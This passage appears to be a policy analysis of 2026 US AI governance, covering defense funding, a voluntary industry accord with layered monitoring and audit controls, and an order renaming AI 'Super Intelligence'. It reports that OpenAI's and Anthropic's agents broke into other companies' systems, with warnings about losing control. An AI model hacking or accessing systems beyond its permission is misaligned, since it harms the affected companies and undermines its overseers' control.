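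Congress may not provide the money. The administration put the $46 billion in a $350 billion package that it wanted lawmakers to pass through reconciliation. The House Appropriations Committee called that strategy "risky and uncoordinated." Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the package into ordinary defense spending, where priorities such as missile defense, autonomous systems and munitions would compete for annual funding. Such disputes between the Pentagon and lawmakers were already common, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026).

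The United States has also limited its effort to deny China chips by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to Chinese buyers. Someone who believed AGI was close and would be decisive would probably find those sales hard to justify. They make more sense to officials who, like Sacks, define winning as a large share of the world market.

The lack of a crash program should make the sabotage that Eric Schmidt and his co-authors warned about less likely, but it may not reassure Beijing much. American companies say they are building superintelligence and American officials say they want dominance, so a Chinese planner could still see much the same threat as a crash program would pose.

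Relying on companies also gives the government less control. The head of a federal program could order it to stop, but a president could get several private labs to pause together only with legal authority or their consent.

### The accord of September 29

The administration had shown some interest in overseeing frontier models before the autumn. In June 2026 Trump issued an order on reviewing them, which Fortune (2026) describes as a reversal. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called it an important step, and Democratic Senator Mark Warner welcomed it, with some criticism. Anthropic was then offering its Mythos model only to trusted partners, such as large technology companies and banks, and had just added 150 organizations to the group.

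By late September OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems, and some technology executives were suggesting that developers risked losing control unless they slowed down. Trump still supported rapid development and more data centers, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. On September 29 he hosted nearly two dozen technology leaders at the White House and signed a one-page accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign.

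Each company that signed promised four layers of control, according to the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during training as well as after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the others' reports and sees that the company fixes problems

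The companies also promised to make sure their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways," which is what OpenAI's agents had done in July. The second layer addresses a failure in that case, where separate OpenAI teams had seen warning signs that a team with authority over all the controls might have connected.

The accord is much weaker on enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding," but it has no legal force. The signers wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. It has no common auditor or agreed way to test models, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could both pass their audits even if one faced much easier tests. The reports go to each company's own board. None of the four layers requires a company to warn the government about an incident, though Paul Triolo considers such warnings necessary for the new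 channel with China to work.

None of the layers specifies when a company should stop training a model, either. The accord may still reduce the pressure that Brundage describes, because a company has less reason to skip tests if it believes its competitors are running them. That belief will be hard to sustain if the competitors' audits stay private or companies outside the accord start to catch up.

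Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). In a Quinnipiac poll taken around that time, 71 percent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI, and 73 percent said they would oppose a new data center in their community.

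### "Super Intelligence" becomes official

Trump also signed an executive order that day, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It requires federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI." Unlike the accord, the order is binding, but only on the executive branch. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* says the new name is meant to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI. Trump explained that the technology is "not artificial" and is very powerful, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

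The order gives Super Intelligence the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. That definition is broad enough to include software that sorts photographs or predicts when a truck will need repairs, which is very far from what researchers mean by superintelligence.

The Pentagon soon renamed its digital and AI office the Super Intelligence Office, without changing existing programs, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The office's chief, Cameron Stanley, said its mission was to "harness the full power of sovereign Super Intelligence to ensure decisive military superiority." The office runs data platforms and a chatbot service, so Stanley was presumably talking about better military software. But rivals who know the older meaning of the word could read his statement as a bid for dominance, and Karl Mueller's argument about rivals' beliefs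 gives officials good reason to avoid that kind of misunderstanding.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a Super Intelligence Force. Its other members are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office and was a managing partner at a venture capital firm. According to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, Trump said the force would protect Americans' interests and coordinate the government's work so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence." Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will also consult consumers, religious organizations, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure.

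The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. It will not be a research laboratory, so it is not the start of a crash program. Clayton is a lawyer and former financial regulator who had led the intelligence community for only two months. But his office lets him ask the spy agencies how close China is to AGI, which outsiders could judge only from public plans and executives' speeches.

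"The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told The Wall Street Journal, but he did not say in the quoted remark what the United States has to be first at. If he meant AGI, James Fearon's argument about nuclear deterrence suggests that coming second would be harmful but survivable. If he meant adoption, the risk is more plausible, but coming first would depend more on procurement and training people than on developing frontier models quickly.

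The Justice Department set up its own task force in a memorandum of October 13 and announced it on November 5. The task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, advise on legislation and deal with Clayton's group, according to the law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It is also meant to protect American leadership from foreign states and criminals who misuse the technology. Prosecutors can deter a chip smuggler or an employee who copies files, but a hacker in China is mostly beyond their reach. The memorandum also favors laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation," which matches Vance's position. Bracewell thinks it is too early to tell what effect the task force will have.

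### Decisions still to come

Congress had not finished the defense authorization act for fiscal 2027 when these bodies began work. By mid-October, the House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the act and the defense spending bill at the same time, partly because the administration had asked for such a large increase, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Congress was still negotiating the final text when Defense Daily published *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. The money for government-owned AI infrastructure therefore depends on a wider argument about the size of the defense budget.

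The president's science adviser also had from September 29 to November 28 to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence. Congress could more easily write rules for the systems that worry people if the definition were narrow enough to exclude ordinary software, rather than just a new name for AI.

The Pentagon's steering committee must report to Congress by January 31, 2027. Clayton's report is due the next day if its 120 days began with Trump's announcement. Congress and the White House would then receive two official studies at almost the same time, one on AGI and the other on "Super Intelligence," which under the president's order can mean any AI.
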